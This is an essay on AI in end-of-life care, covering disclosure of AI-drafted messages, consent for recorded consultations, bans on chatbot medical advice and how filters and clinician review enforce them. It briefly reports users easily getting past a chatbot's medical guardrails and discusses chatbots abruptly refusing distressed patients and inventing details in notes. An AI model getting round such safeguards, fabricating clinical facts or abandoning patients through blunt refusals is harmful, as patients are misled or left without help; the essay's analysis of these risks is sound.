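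Kusterbeck reports that the palliative care providers interviewed by Kathryn Huber, Matthew DeCamp and colleagues saw AI prognosis as a form of screening for the end of life. This comparison supports giving patients a general notice, because people who go for cancer screening know that someone is looking for cancer. DeCamp also asks whether everyone with access to the record should see the score or only the palliative care team. Limiting it to the palliative care team seems safer, since a receptionist or physiotherapist could accidentally reveal it.

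Hospitals can also involve patients directly. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a trial with 4,450 high-risk patients, tested prompts to clinicians, to patients and to both. Prompting both only marginally increased recorded conversations, but patients who receive a prompt at least know that the hospital is trying to start the conversation.

### When the doctor's words are partly a machine's

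A man with lung cancer messages his doctor through the hospital's website to ask whether another round of chemotherapy is worth it before his daughter's wedding. Ten minutes later he receives a warm, clear answer under the doctor's name, drafted by an AI system.

*AI in Healthcare*, a briefing from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, warns that sending AI drafts under a clinician's own name could be deceptive, because patients expect such messages to express a person's judgement. The man trusts that his doctor has read his question and that the answer is what she thinks. His trust is justified if she checked the draft against his scans and rewrote the part about the wedding, but she has let him down if she only glanced at it before sending it, even if every word was correct. The briefing notes that clinicians remain legally responsible for these messages but may rely on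 the drafts too readily.

Whether patients should be told about AI depends more on what it contributed than on how many words it wrote. Few patients would care that software had corrected a doctor's spelling. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a doctor who recommends prostate surgery and explains it carefully, but does not mention that she based the recommendation on an AI's analysis. Her patient would probably think that the judgement, like the explanation, was her own. An AI draft that tells a seriously ill patient most people in his position choose comfort care also contributes to the judgement, because it favours an answer before the doctor starts to edit.

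Live suggestions raise the same issue on a smaller scale. If a screen reminds a doctor that his patient's granddaughter was due to start school, he can honestly say, "I see from your notes that your granddaughter was starting school. How is she getting on?" If he says that he has been thinking about the girl all week, he is claiming a concern that came from the screen. Patients do not expect doctors to remember everything, so he loses almost nothing by mentioning the notes.

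Experiments on labels and empathy suggest that disclosing AI use makes messages feel slightly worse. These experiments are the closest evidence available about trust, but they do not show whether patients would keep trusting a doctor they had known for years after reading a label, or after discovering that there should have been one. Cohen told STAT that trust in AI could plummet if patients learned of its widespread use only afterwards, which is a plausible prediction but not yet evidence.

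A consistent labelling rule also helps patients trust the messages that doctors write themselves. Suppose AI drafts three in ten of a hospital's messages and the hospital labels none of them. A patient who knows this has to allow a 30% chance that any given message began as an AI draft, even one his doctor wrote herself. If the hospital labels every AI draft, he can assume that his doctor wrote any unlabelled message. The label should also say what the doctor did, for instance that she read his question and checked the answer against his results, because "Written with AI" doesn't tell him whether she did either.

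A label disclosing the use of AI would ruin a few messages. A widow who reads "AI helped to write this letter" under her husband's doctor's condolences may wish that she had never received it. It is better for the doctor to write such a letter without AI than to use AI and leave out the label. Some doctors who write stiffly or are working in a second language may send nothing without help, but they could write three plain sentences themselves, which would probably mean more to her than a fluent page written with AI.

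### When software listens and writes the note

Many hospitals now use software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The Hastings Center's *A Patient's Journey with Medical AI* follows an imaginary patient, Mrs. Jones, to an appointment where such software is running without her knowledge. Her doctor keeps eye contact and asks careful questions, unlike the distracted doctors she has seen before. The software then summarises the visit, suggests a diagnosis and recommends next steps. Its vendor may use the data to improve its products.

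The doctor's attention to Mrs. Jones was real, and the software may have made it possible. But she could reasonably feel betrayed, because she chose her words for one listener. This matters far more when the conversation is about dying. A woman might tell her doctor that she is only continuing treatment for her husband's sake, because she believes that the words will stay in the room, or that the doctor will have the tact to leave them out of a record that her husband helps her read. Software that writes down everything will include them unless the doctor removes them afterwards.

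The doctor should tell the patient before the conversation begins that it will be recorded so that AI can write the note. This can be awkward at a delicate moment, and some people will say less once they know. Staff can make it easier by explaining the recording when she books or arrives, so that the doctor only has to check that she is still happy with it. He can offer to turn it off at any point, and do so without being asked if she lowers her voice. If she would rather not be recorded, he can write the note himself. If she holds back because of the recording, the hospital saves a few minutes of typing, but the conversation no longer serves its purpose.

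Errors in the note can also damage a patient's trust. The Hastings Center briefing warns that AI systems that write clinical notes may misread context, write plausible but incorrect accounts, and do worse with accents and speech that differ from their training data. For example, a patient whose brother spent a year on a ventilator might say "I don't want to end up like my brother", meaning only that she would not want to be on one that long. The system could record this as "patient declines ventilation". That sentence would look normal to the doctor who signed the note that evening and to an emergency doctor who read it six months later.

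The Serious Illness Conversation Guide already asks the doctor to repeat back what he heard. If he reads the AI-drafted summary aloud instead, the patient can hear how the software summarized her words and correct it immediately. He should then sign the note as his own, so that she knows who is responsible for it. According to the briefing, it is unclear whether the clinician, the hospital or the vendor is responsible when such a note is wrong, and a dying patient does not have time to wait for them to settle it.

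### What may be done with recorded words about dying

The note may be two paragraphs long, while the recording holds an hour of someone's fears, family quarrels and religious doubts. Both Hastings Center pieces point out that such data can have value beyond the patient's care, for research, improving services or a company. Baier's question of what the patient entrusted, and for what purpose, is one way to sort these uses. That approach would seem to require the permissions in the table.

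| Use of the recording | Who mainly benefits | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the note and planning her care | The patient | Agreement to the recording |
| Checking the note for errors | The patient | The same agreement, if staff delete the audio soon afterwards |
| Research or teaching | Other patients | A separate choice that does not affect her care |
| Improving a company's product | The company, and perhaps other patients | A separate choice that names the company |
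| Training a preference predictor | The patient and her surrogate | Specific permission while she has capacity |

Asking patients about each use of a recording separately matters because a single signature can cover uses they did not have in mind. A woman who agrees to "the use of AI to support documentation" is probably thinking of the note, not of engineers listening to her cry. Removing names, which hospitals often hope will solve this, may not be enough. A story about a farmer with three sons, one of whom no longer speaks to him, may identify him to everyone in his village. Even if nobody could recognise him, he may not want his last conversation with his doctor to help sell software. Other patients would be pleased that their words might help a young doctor handle these conversations better, but a hospital has to ask to find out who they are.

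Most people who give data to a company or a research project can change their minds later, but a dying patient may have only weeks to do so. Once developers have trained a model on her words, deleting the recording will not remove what the model has learned. Someone who has just talked about her own death is in no state to weigh up a licensing agreement, so it is safer to wait a few days before asking to use the recording for anything beyond her care, and to ask again later. If she dies or loses capacity before anyone asks, the hospital should assume the answer was no.

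A patient's daughter might long to hear her mother's voice again, but be badly hurt by what her mother said about her in the recording. The hospital cannot tell which would matter more. While the mother is alive, a nurse can ask her who may listen, to which parts, and whether she would like to record something else for her daughter.

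## The limits designers and clinicians have proposed

Even with a patient's permission to record her, a hospital has to decide what AI may do during the conversation. Designers and clinicians have proposed limits on what a program may say, which parts of the conversation it may handle, who must be nearby, and how the hospital should supervise it.

A short exchange is a good test of these proposals. A program asks a woman whose bowel cancer has spread to her liver what matters most to her, and she replies, "Will the chemotherapy work?" She may want to know the answer, she may be saying that this is what matters most to her, or she may be frightened and want somebody to talk to. "Work" could mean a cure, a smaller tumour or enough time to see her son marry, and the odds of each are quite different.

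### Banning medical advice

Rahman and colleagues banned ED GOAL-AI from discussing diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Without the ban, the program might tell a woman with cancer that her chemotherapy shrinks tumours in about half of patients. The figure could be accurate and still mislead her, because the program does not have yesterday's scan, which showed new growth. She might agree to another round because of the figure, and her doctor would take that as her settled wish. She might also hear "half" as a death sentence, with nobody there to explain it. If her doctor then gave her a different figure, she would not know whom to believe. The ban therefore helps protect patients' autonomy, emotional safety and trust.

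In *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care*, Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model error, which is a false or misleading output, from a pathway error, in which an exchange leads to an unsafe decision or delay. A true statement can lead to a pathway error if a patient applies it to herself without the facts that would change what it means for her.

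A ban also needs a definition of what it covers. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, wrote one for g-AMIE, a restricted version of Google's AMIE that takes a patient's history and leaves the advice to a doctor. They define individualised medical advice as either a diagnosis fitted to the patient's own symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation fitted to the patient's needs, such as a treatment, a test or a change in lifestyle. This works for urgent care, but a patient who asks "Will the chemotherapy work?" is asking for a prognosis, which is neither. If a serious illness program borrowed this definition, its ban would not cover the kind of question its patients are most likely to press.

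Even with a definition, people disagree about what breaks the ban. Three raters checked 1,309 turns of dialogue from an earlier version of AMIE and agreed on 80% of them. In one doubtful case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure. In another, a nurse practitioner explained what a molar pregnancy is to a patient who already had the laboratory report. Serious illness conversations probably contain more of these cases. "Chemotherapy makes many people tired" is general information, but it can work as advice for someone deciding whether to continue treatment.

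### Four ways to enforce the ban

The easiest method is to write the ban into the model's instructions. Vedadi and colleagues consider this insufficient, because worried patients press for an answer and a model tuned to be helpful may give one. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* reports that workshop participants in Argentina could easily get past a chatbot's medical guardrails, even though it ended every reply by suggesting they see a doctor.

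Developers can also train the model on examples of the behaviour they want, as Rahman and colleagues did with their 500 artificial conversations. Training makes the right reply more likely but does not guarantee it, and ED GOAL-AI still invented a diagnosis. Training also works best for situations the developers foresaw. Their examples would surely include patients who ask about treatment, but perhaps not a patient who does so when asked about her values.

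A third method is to check each reply before the patient receives it. In g-AMIE, a second model screens every message for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary, but no more than three times because the patient is waiting. Vedadi and colleagues tested the system in 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients. Two groups of clinicians also texted with the actors under the same ban on medical advice.

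| | Consultations rated free of medical advice | Consultations with definite medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 5% |
| Early-career primary care doctors | 71.7% | 15% |

The doctors did worst, but their ordinary work is largely giving advice, and nobody had trained them to withhold it. A single rater judged each consultation. By Carter and Woolson's formula, finding no definite breach in 60 consultations rules out only breach rates above about 5%.

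Filters can let through too much or block too much. If a model says something it should not in one conversation in 50, and the filter misses one in ten of these, then one patient in 500 will hear it, assuming the two fail independently. Both parts of g-AMIE run on the same Gemini model, so a phrase that the first part fails to recognise as advice may get past the second as well. A filter that blocks too much can also do harm. If a patient says that she wants to stop chemotherapy, that may be the most important sentence of the conversation, and the program has to be able to repeat it back to her, but a crude filter might delete it.

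The last method is to have a person watch the conversation, as doctors did throughout the AMIE study by Brodeur and colleagues. This is probably the safest arrangement, but it takes up a doctor's time for the whole of each chat. Vedadi and colleagues describe a less demanding one at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over. ED GOAL-AI's conversations averaged four and a half minutes, so under Alan's rule the woman might have finished before anyone read what the program had told her.

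With g-AMIE, the doctor reviews the case only after the conversation. This review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. Late review is safe in this system because the patient gets no advice until the doctor approves it. But late review would not help the woman with bowel cancer if the program had already frightened her.

The best answer to her question is probably a fixed reply that a clinician wrote in advance, because the model can't add a prognosis to text it doesn't generate. The filter can check the rest of the conversation. The remaining question is what the fixed reply should say.

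### Where redirection protects and where it abandons

If the program follows its instructions, it tells the woman that it can hear this is important, says that it cannot discuss treatment, suggests that she ask her doctor, and then asks whether she has talked to her family about her care. This protects her from a misleading figure, but it also changes the subject without answering the one question she had.

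Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the worst version of this "abrupt refusal secondary harm", meaning psychological harm from a chatbot that suddenly ends an emotionally charged conversation for safety reasons. They compare it to a therapist stopping treatment without any transition, which the profession regards as abandonment. Their evidence is slight, mainly psychotherapy theory and reports from users of general chatbots, including one who felt rejected when a safety warning broke off a conversation about trauma. Declining one question is also milder than ending a conversation, though the difference is small if it is the only question a dying person has.

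*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either becomes more insistent or gives up. It is still sensible to give every patient who asks about survival the same first answer, because varying it might reveal the prognosis. But if a patient asks again, instead of repeating that answer, the program should stop asking its own questions and offer to fetch someone.

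Ni and Yang suggest a gentler sequence. Before anything sensitive comes up, the program explains which subjects it has to limit. When the patient raises one, it acknowledges what she said, explains the limit in plain language, and makes clear that the limit comes from its design and not from anything she did. It then offers at least two next steps and checks that the one she picks suits her. Nobody has tested this sequence yet, and it is too long for someone who is short of breath. Some of the sample wording is also dishonest, such as a line that proposes a step "within what's safe for both of us" when the program is in no danger.

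A shorter reply could keep the best parts: "I can't answer that, because it depends on things about your cancer that I don't know. I can send your question to your cancer doctor now, or ask a nurse to come. Would you like either?" After she has chosen, the program might ask what she hopes the chemotherapy will do for her. Asking earlier would sound like an evasion. The question gives no medical advice, and her answer would help the doctor who calls her back.

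The reply is honest only if someone actually receives the question. Sidiropoulou and colleagues use the term "returnability" for a patient's ability to get back to an identifiable professional who has the responsibility and the capacity to act. They cite an evaluation in which 97% of chatbot replies to 908 real medical queries advised the user to consult a professional, and point out that this advice does not mean the user reached one. Vedadi and colleagues describe a program, ASHABot, that handles this better. When it cannot answer a question from a community health worker in India, it sends the question to nurse-midwives, who agree on an answer. A hospital could do the same with the woman's question, so that she does not have to find the courage to ask again.

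It also matters whom the program sends the patient to. If she has already asked her cancer doctor and he changed the subject, telling her to ask him again is close to useless, and she should be able to choose a palliative care nurse instead. If nobody replies by evening, she may well type the question into a general chatbot. About a third of the 2,002 American adults in a 2025 survey cited by Sidiropoulou and colleagues had used a language model for a health question. The chatbot would probably answer her, and the hospital would never know. So a strict ban with no follow-up may only move her question to a system with fewer safeguards.

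### Leaving the talking to people

A hospital can avoid many of these problems by giving AI a smaller role. In 2022, Chua and colleagues proposed that software identify patients, help with notes and find earlier conversations in the record. Before a visit, a chatbot would serve as "a basic data-gathering agent", asking patients about their priorities and their understanding of their prognosis. The clinician would interpret the answers, respond to emotion and reach a decision with the patient. Chua and colleagues thought patients might also use the time before the visit to reflect and talk to people they trust.

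They cautioned that some patients would prefer to have the whole conversation with a clinician, that researchers still had to find out whether a chatbot would distress seriously ill people, and that patients who spoke little English or had no broadband could be disadvantaged. The proposal protects trust by keeping decisions with someone who is answerable for them. Its weak point is the assumption that data gathering is a basic task. Asking a patient what she understands of her illness collects information for the doctor, but it may also be the first time anyone has asked her to think about it. She may naturally respond, "Will the chemotherapy work?", which a data-gathering agent cannot answer.

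Zhao and colleagues would keep AI out of the conversation with the patient altogether. They interviewed nine emergency doctors and two nurses at American academic hospitals, and divided the clinicians' work into identifying patients, preparing, holding the conversation and documenting it. Their four design guidelines follow that sequence and add feedback at the end. Nobody had built the system, so the table lists foreseeable failures rather than observed ones.

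| Guideline | What the software would do | Limit on the software | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information at a glance | Summarise the illness, resuscitation status and earlier conversations, and point out what is missing | Links to the original notes, so that the clinician can check | An outdated wish looks current |
| Quiet support during the conversation | Listen, with the patient's consent, and show short prompts on a screen to one side | Clinicians may ignore it, and it does not score or classify the patient's emotions | The clinician looks at the screen and not at the patient |
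| Notes that give reasons | Draft a note with the values behind a choice, and track which subjects remain | Clinicians edit and approve every note | A tired clinician approves it unread |
| Feedback straight afterwards | Say what went well and suggest other phrasing | Brief, and for the clinician's own learning | Managers start using it to rate staff |

The guidelines address what Zhao and colleagues call the "empathy-efficiency paradox". Their interviewees feared that software would distance them from their patients, but also asked for software so that they could be more present. An emergency doctor searching scattered notes for a resuscitation order has little attention left for a frightened family. If software finds the order, she can sit down and listen, but if it prompts her every few seconds, it takes up the attention it was supposed to free. One doctor worried that patients would see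 questions from an electronic tool as not "coming from the heart". Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI should handle information at the edge of the clinician's attention and leave empathy to the clinician.

This is a good rule for designers, but it assumes that clinicians will spend the time they save on the patient in front of them. One of the doctors interviewed thought that automated notes could save close to half of his working hours, which he "could actually be spending with seeing more patients". That would help the people in the waiting room, but the conversation with the woman with bowel cancer would be as short as before. Whether efficiency leads to empathy therefore depends on how the hospital schedules its staff, which software design cannot settle.

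The rule against scoring emotions is also harder to follow than it looks. Zhao and colleagues argue that software that judges feelings could undermine trust at a critical moment. But they also want the software to detect an emotional outburst and suggest calming words, which requires some interpretation of emotion. A rule that a hospital could check would let the software react during the conversation but bar it from storing or reporting a rating of how the patient felt.

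Prompts shown to the doctor can also influence the patient's choice. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a patient says that he just wants to be comfortable, and the prompt suggests that he may prefer comfort care, though he might only have wanted another pillow. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by including an instruction to explore what "comfort" means to him. For the woman, a prompt such as "She asked whether chemotherapy will work. What would 'working' mean to her?" would help a doctor who was about to start quoting response rates. The doctor can then answer her, whereas ED GOAL-AI would have had to refer the question to a clinician.

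Limits on an AI's role are the easiest to enforce because designers can build them into what the software is able to do. A program that has no way of speaking to patients cannot give them a prognosis. Similarly, a hospital can set up its records so that a draft note is not added until a clinician signs it. One of the six hospice professionals interviewed by Ahmad, Mason and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on AI in Palliative Care* wanted a similar system, one that presents its findings and asks the clinician to confirm them.

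A clinician's approval improves an AI draft less than one might expect. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes contained invented details, while the doctors misremembered something in 21% of theirs. The supervising doctors were good at removing such errors, but their edits did not improve the list of likely diagnoses in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases and made it worse in 21.7%. The patient is a better judge of a draft about a serious illness conversation than any doctor who was not present.

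### Staff nearby, stopping rules and local storage

Rahman and colleagues also limited the setting by keeping staff in the room, using a stopping rule and storing data locally. The staff and the stopping rule mainly protect emotional safety, while local storage protects trust because a patient's words about dying do not pass through a company's servers.

Having staff in the room helps only if they may join in. Rahman and colleagues told staff not to guide the discussion, which was reasonable in a study testing the program. But if the woman asked about her chemotherapy on an ordinary ward, a nurse who looked away and left the conversation to the tablet would hurt her more than the tablet could. Staff should be allowed to put the tablet aside and sit down with her.

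A stopping rule can also miss a patient who needs to talk to a person. The woman's question, asked calmly, would not have met any of the conditions under which Brodeur and colleagues' supervisors were to stop AMIE. She could leave the conversation disappointed and more afraid, and the hospital would count it as a success. One remedy is to send a person whenever a question about survival or treatment goes unanswered, whether or not the patient seems upset.

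Keeping people available at all hours is difficult. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* describes a planned pilot study in which relatives of nursing home residents can use a chatbot about advance care planning at any hour for ten days, while a research nurse answers their queries during working hours. This arrangement is a sensible compromise for general education. But a daughter who writes late on a Friday because her mother has stopped eating may have to wait until Monday for the nurse's reply, and the chatbot should tell her so before she begins.

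The same plan shows the limits of secure storage. The team keeps the logs on a university drive that only its researchers can open. But the material reaches families through services such as WhatsApp and WeChat, so the researchers also tell participants not to reveal anything that could identify them, an instruction that is hard to follow when asking for advice about one's mother.

Fully local systems avoid this problem, but they can make conversation more awkward. Rahman and colleagues found that their device's limited computing power kept the conversation from flowing naturally. A larger model on a company's servers might have understood the woman better and replied less clumsily, so protecting her privacy could make her somewhat less emotionally safe. Hospitals with larger computers of their own can reduce this risk, but small hospices mostly cannot.

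### Rules for the hospital

Rhee, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists*, asked people on several sides of the issue what would make AI acceptable in palliative care. The 22 participants were six patients, four care partners (the relatives or friends who help look after them), five clinicians, three bioethicists and four people who were both clinicians and bioethicists. Rhee and colleagues drew five themes from the interviews:

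1. The relationship between doctor and patient matters more than how well the AI performs.
2. People have intuition and a sense of nuance that AI lacks.
3. AI tools need oversight.
4. Any new AI tool should come with a process for educating patients.
5. AI could make care for serious illness more efficient and more consistent, and extend it to more people.

Based on these, they recommended that hospitals set up oversight committees, reflect on what humans uniquely contribute to care, educate patients about the tools before using them, and use data only for clinical care.

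The first theme is the strongest claim, because it means that a more accurate program would not be enough. It also fits the woman's case, since she would probably rather hear "I don't know yet" from her own doctor than a precise estimate from a tablet. But the sample supports the claim only modestly. All the patients and care partners came from one hospital clinic, the clinicians and ethicists took part because they knew about AI tools and were interested in them, and the average age was 48, younger than most people who are dying. A hospital can use the study to anticipate worries, but not to estimate how common they are.

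An oversight committee protects patients mainly by noticing patterns. A nurse who sees one woman turn away from a tablet may think little of it. A committee that reads a sample of transcripts each month could find that one patient in eight asks about treatment and that half of those patients stop talking after the program's standard reply. It could then have the reply rewritten or withdraw the program. The committee fails if it only approves software before purchase, or if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone.

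Patient education would help the woman more than any other recommendation here, and it costs little. If a nurse has told her that the tablet asks about her wishes, cannot answer questions about her treatment, and passes such questions to a named person, she will not take its refusal to answer as a rejection. Knowing this also supports her autonomy, because she can decide whether a conversation on those terms is worth having. A leaflet among the admission papers would not achieve this. Staff need to understand the tool before they can explain it, and none of the hospice professionals Ahmad and colleagues interviewed in 2022 had received training in AI.

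Patients could also help decide how such tools work. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a review of 15 studies, found that palliative care patients supplied recordings and measurements but had no clearly documented part in designing the tools or interpreting the results. Zhao and colleagues did not interview patients either. A patient might well have pointed out that people who are asked what matters to them will ask about their treatment.

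Restricting data to clinical care is the simplest of the four recommendations, and it protects trust well because patients can easily understand it. A hospital can enforce it through contracts and by controlling who can open the recordings. It is stricter than asking each patient about each use, since it would turn away even the woman who wants her words to help others. It also conflicts with what developers need. Rahman and colleagues want later versions of their program to learn from more real conversations so that it responds better to emotion. The woman's question about her chemotherapy is the kind of example they lack, but under this rule they could not train on it even if she offered it.

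## Whether some conversations must stay with people

Designers and clinicians adopted most of these limits because programs make mistakes. Rahman and colleagues banned medical statements because a language model may invent them, and they kept staff in the room in case something went wrong. Suppose a few years from now a program can read the scans of the woman with bowel cancer, estimate her chances better than her doctor can, and notice when her voice starts to shake. Many people would then let it answer her question about chemotherapy. Anyone who still wants a person to answer needs a reason that does not depend on how well the program performs.

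### Limits that better software would remove

A contingent limit exists because of a fault in the program, so the reason for it disappears once someone shows that the fault is fixed, whereas a principled limit applies however well the program performs.

| Limit | Reason for it | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program makes no medical statements | It may invent a diagnosis | Evidence that it errs less often than clinicians |
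| Staff stay close by | It misses distress | Evidence that it notices distress and gets help in time |
| No questions about dying at night | Nobody is free to come | More night staff, whatever the software can do |
| A named clinician answers for each conversation | Software cannot answer for itself | Nothing that makes the software more accurate |

A hospital needs to know whether a limit it sets on AI rests on principle or on the software's current faults. If it leaves prognosis to doctors only because software makes errors, it will have no reason to refuse a program that makes fewer errors than its doctors. But a hospital that treats every fault as a matter of principle will keep refusing help even after patients could use it safely.

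Most public resistance to AI seems to depend on how well it works and how much it costs. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked 2,357 American adults to rate jobs from a list of 940. Each person rated a job twice, first with AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply. The share of occupations people supported automating rose from 30% to 58%. A small group of jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits. A doctor who talks with someone about dying does work quite close to a priest's or a therapist's, so many people would probably put that conversation in the same group.

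People's feelings about AI may or may not be a good guide to what hospitals should do. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said that proof of its benefits would not change their minds. The researchers take this as a sign that moral intuition comes before reasoning. Such an intuition might reflect something important, or it might be unease that fades with familiarity. To find out, we have to look at the arguments behind it.

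### Someone to answer for the words

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw one difficulty in 1972. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes his warning that "no human is any longer responsible" for what the machine says, which leaves people no basis for challenging it. For conversations about dying, the argument would go like this:

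1. Words about dying can wrong a patient, whether they are false, careless or just badly timed.
2. A patient whom they wrong should be able to turn to someone who can own the words, explain them and apologise.
3. A program can do none of these things.
4. Therefore a person must hold the conversation.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, compare two diagnostic errors that leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a doctor misses the right diagnosis. She may not know why, but she and the patient both know that she must answer for it. Her reputation, confidence and job are at stake, and the patient's pain may make her more careful with the next person. In the second, an automated system makes the error after the patient uploads test results, and the medical staff only check samples of its work. This patient does not know whom to face, and nobody on the team has any particular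 reason to think it should be them. Vallor and Vierkant call the missing relationship a vulnerability gap.

Explaining one's actions matters least. As Vallor and Vierkant point out, people often give false accounts of why they acted, and we still hold them responsible. *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* sets out the philosopher Daniel Tigard's view that medical AI creates no responsibility gap, partly for this reason and partly because the people who choose to use an opaque system are accountable for that choice. Tigard may well be right about blame, but a patient who knows that somebody chose the software still has nobody to talk to. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2020) distinguishes what someone is responsible for from whom they are responsible to, and a dying patient cares a good deal about the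 second.

A human apology is harder to replace. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that when medicine errs, those involved have to admit the failure, promise to do better and make sure the patient did not suffer for nothing. A program can produce the sentence "I'm sorry I upset you", but it has no shame to overcome and no standing to promise to do better. Its developers can sometimes keep that promise very well, since they can fix every copy at once, but they will probably never meet the patient.

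The step from the third point to the conclusion is weak, because one person can answer for words that somebody or something else produced. In Vallor and Vierkant's own example, the medic who receives an automated diagnosis also invented the system, built it and is its only user, and nobody doubts that this medic must face the patient. Answerability therefore requires a person to be responsible for every conversation about dying, but that person need not do all the talking. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 review of AI in gastroenterology, similarly holds that responsibility stays with clinicians and their institutions, and that future technology should not change this.

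Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who faces stranded passengers but did nothing to strand them and can do nothing to help. Hospitals could easily put a nurse in the same position by simply naming her on a form as the person responsible. To answer properly for what the program said, she would have to know the patient, read the conversation the same day, be able to correct the record, and have the authority to get the program withdrawn. She would also have to respond quickly, because the patient may die before a letter of apology that takes six weeks arrives.

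Vallor and Vierkant concede that bureaucracies had this gap long before AI. A patient may hear bad news from one doctor on Monday and find on Tuesday that he is off duty and his colleague knows nothing about it, and banning AI from the ward would not help her.

### Someone who will die too

Even if a hospital arranges for someone to be answerable, the program will still not be mortal. *What Does a Chatbot Know About Life?* (2026) takes its title from a question asked by a participant in a survey about planning for the end of life. The question seems to reflect the idea that a dying person needs someone who is also mortal. A nurse will die one day and has probably lost people she loved.

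Clinicians share the patient's mortality, but it is not obvious how much this helps the patient. A 28-year-old doctor knows that he will die, but mostly as a distant fact. Clinicians seldom mention their own deaths to patients, and few patients would want them to. A psalm can comfort a dying woman who is alone, so comfort does not always require another mortal in the room. Someone might reply that a mortal wrote the psalm and meant it. A language model's sentences also come from human writing, but from so many people, and so indirectly, that none of them is speaking to her.

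A better version of the argument is that a clinician gives up time to sit with a patient. The choice to spend half an hour there rather than elsewhere means more because the clinician's life is limited. A program gives up nothing, since it can hold a thousand other conversations at the same time, and improving the software wouldn't change that.

This supports a right to human company, though not a rule that a person must ask every question. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, director of Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, makes a similar distinction in the Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*. She would want people around during an operation even if a robot performed it because it got better results. Similarly, a program could ask a woman about her care while her sister sits beside her, and she might prefer that to being questioned by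 a stranger.

### A doctor on a screen in Fremont

In March 2019 Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, arrived by ambulance at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Fremont, California, struggling to breathe. The next night, shortly after his daughter Catherine had left his bedside, a machine with a video screen rolled into his room in intensive care. According to CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die*, a doctor on the screen went through his scan results, which Catherine summed up as "no lungs left", and could recommend only comfort care. Quintana was hard of hearing in one ear, and the machine could not reach the other side of the bed, so his granddaughter had to tell him what the doctor had said. He died the next day.

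*In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (MPR News, 2019) reports that a nurse came in with the machine but stayed silent, and that the granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, did not recognise the doctor. Catherine Quintana told the Associated Press, in *California Man Learns He’s Dying from Doctor on Robot Video* (2019), that giving normal news by video was fine, but that news like this "should be done by a human being and not a machine".

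A human doctor held the conversation through a device the family called a robot, and no AI chose the words. The doctor was mortal, could be held to account by the profession, and may have felt sorry for the old man. If accountability and mortality were all that mattered, the family would have had little to complain about.

If the same doctor, still a stranger, had stood at the bedside and spoken in the same matter-of-fact way into Quintana's deaf ear, the family would have been less shocked, but most of what went wrong would have remained. If the doctor had stayed on the screen, but the nurse had warned the family, waited until Catherine was back, sat on the side where Quintana could hear, and repeated each sentence to him, I doubt that reporters would have heard about it.

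Most of the wrong therefore lay in the lack of any warning, familiar face or help with hearing, and in the silence of the nurse in the room. Video alone does not seem to insult people. In the trial by Ouchi and colleagues, nurses talked to patients by video, and three quarters of the patients felt completely heard. But those patients had agreed to the conversation, and nobody was telling them that they had days to live.

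Catherine Quintana's remark still contains an argument about respect. The way a hospital delivers news shows how much the patient matters to it, and sending a machine to announce a death suggests that he was not worth a visit in person. This would be disrespectful even if every word was accurate and the patient understood it perfectly, so better software would not fix it.

But whether a machine suggests this depends on the circumstances. Using the screen looks like convenience if a doctor was free down the corridor, but it may have been the most respectful option the hospital had if the only lung specialist awake was a hundred miles away. Kaiser called the case highly unusual, said that it did not encourage technology as a replacement for personal contact, and regretted falling short of the family's expectations. Catherine also complained that nobody had told her the hospital worked this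 way, a problem a hospital can fix without giving up the screens.

The patient's own choice matters even more. A man who asks to hear his results by video because he hates hospitals is not disrespected when the hospital agrees. The respect argument therefore sets a limit that applies however good the machine is, but the patient, not the hospital, can waive it.

### Weizenbaum's objection to machines that do the job well

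Weizenbaum's most popular script for ELIZA, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that some work should stay with people even if computers could do it. Berry quotes him as accepting that computers can make psychiatric judgements and may sometimes decide correctly, but insisting that "they ought not be given such tasks". According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, he called the idea of a computer as judge, therapist or teacher "a monstrous obscenity".

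His reason was that such roles need respect, compassion and wisdom, which machines lack. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the distinction he relied on. Deciding is a calculation that can be programmed, whereas choosing takes judgement, which includes emotion and other things that cannot be calculated.

Brendel says that if an AI estimates a patient's chance of survival at less than 5%, that number does not settle what anyone ought to do. The same 5% might be worth fighting for after a violent assault, but not for someone who has been ill for years, has had a wonderful life and does not want to go through it all again, so a person still has to decide.

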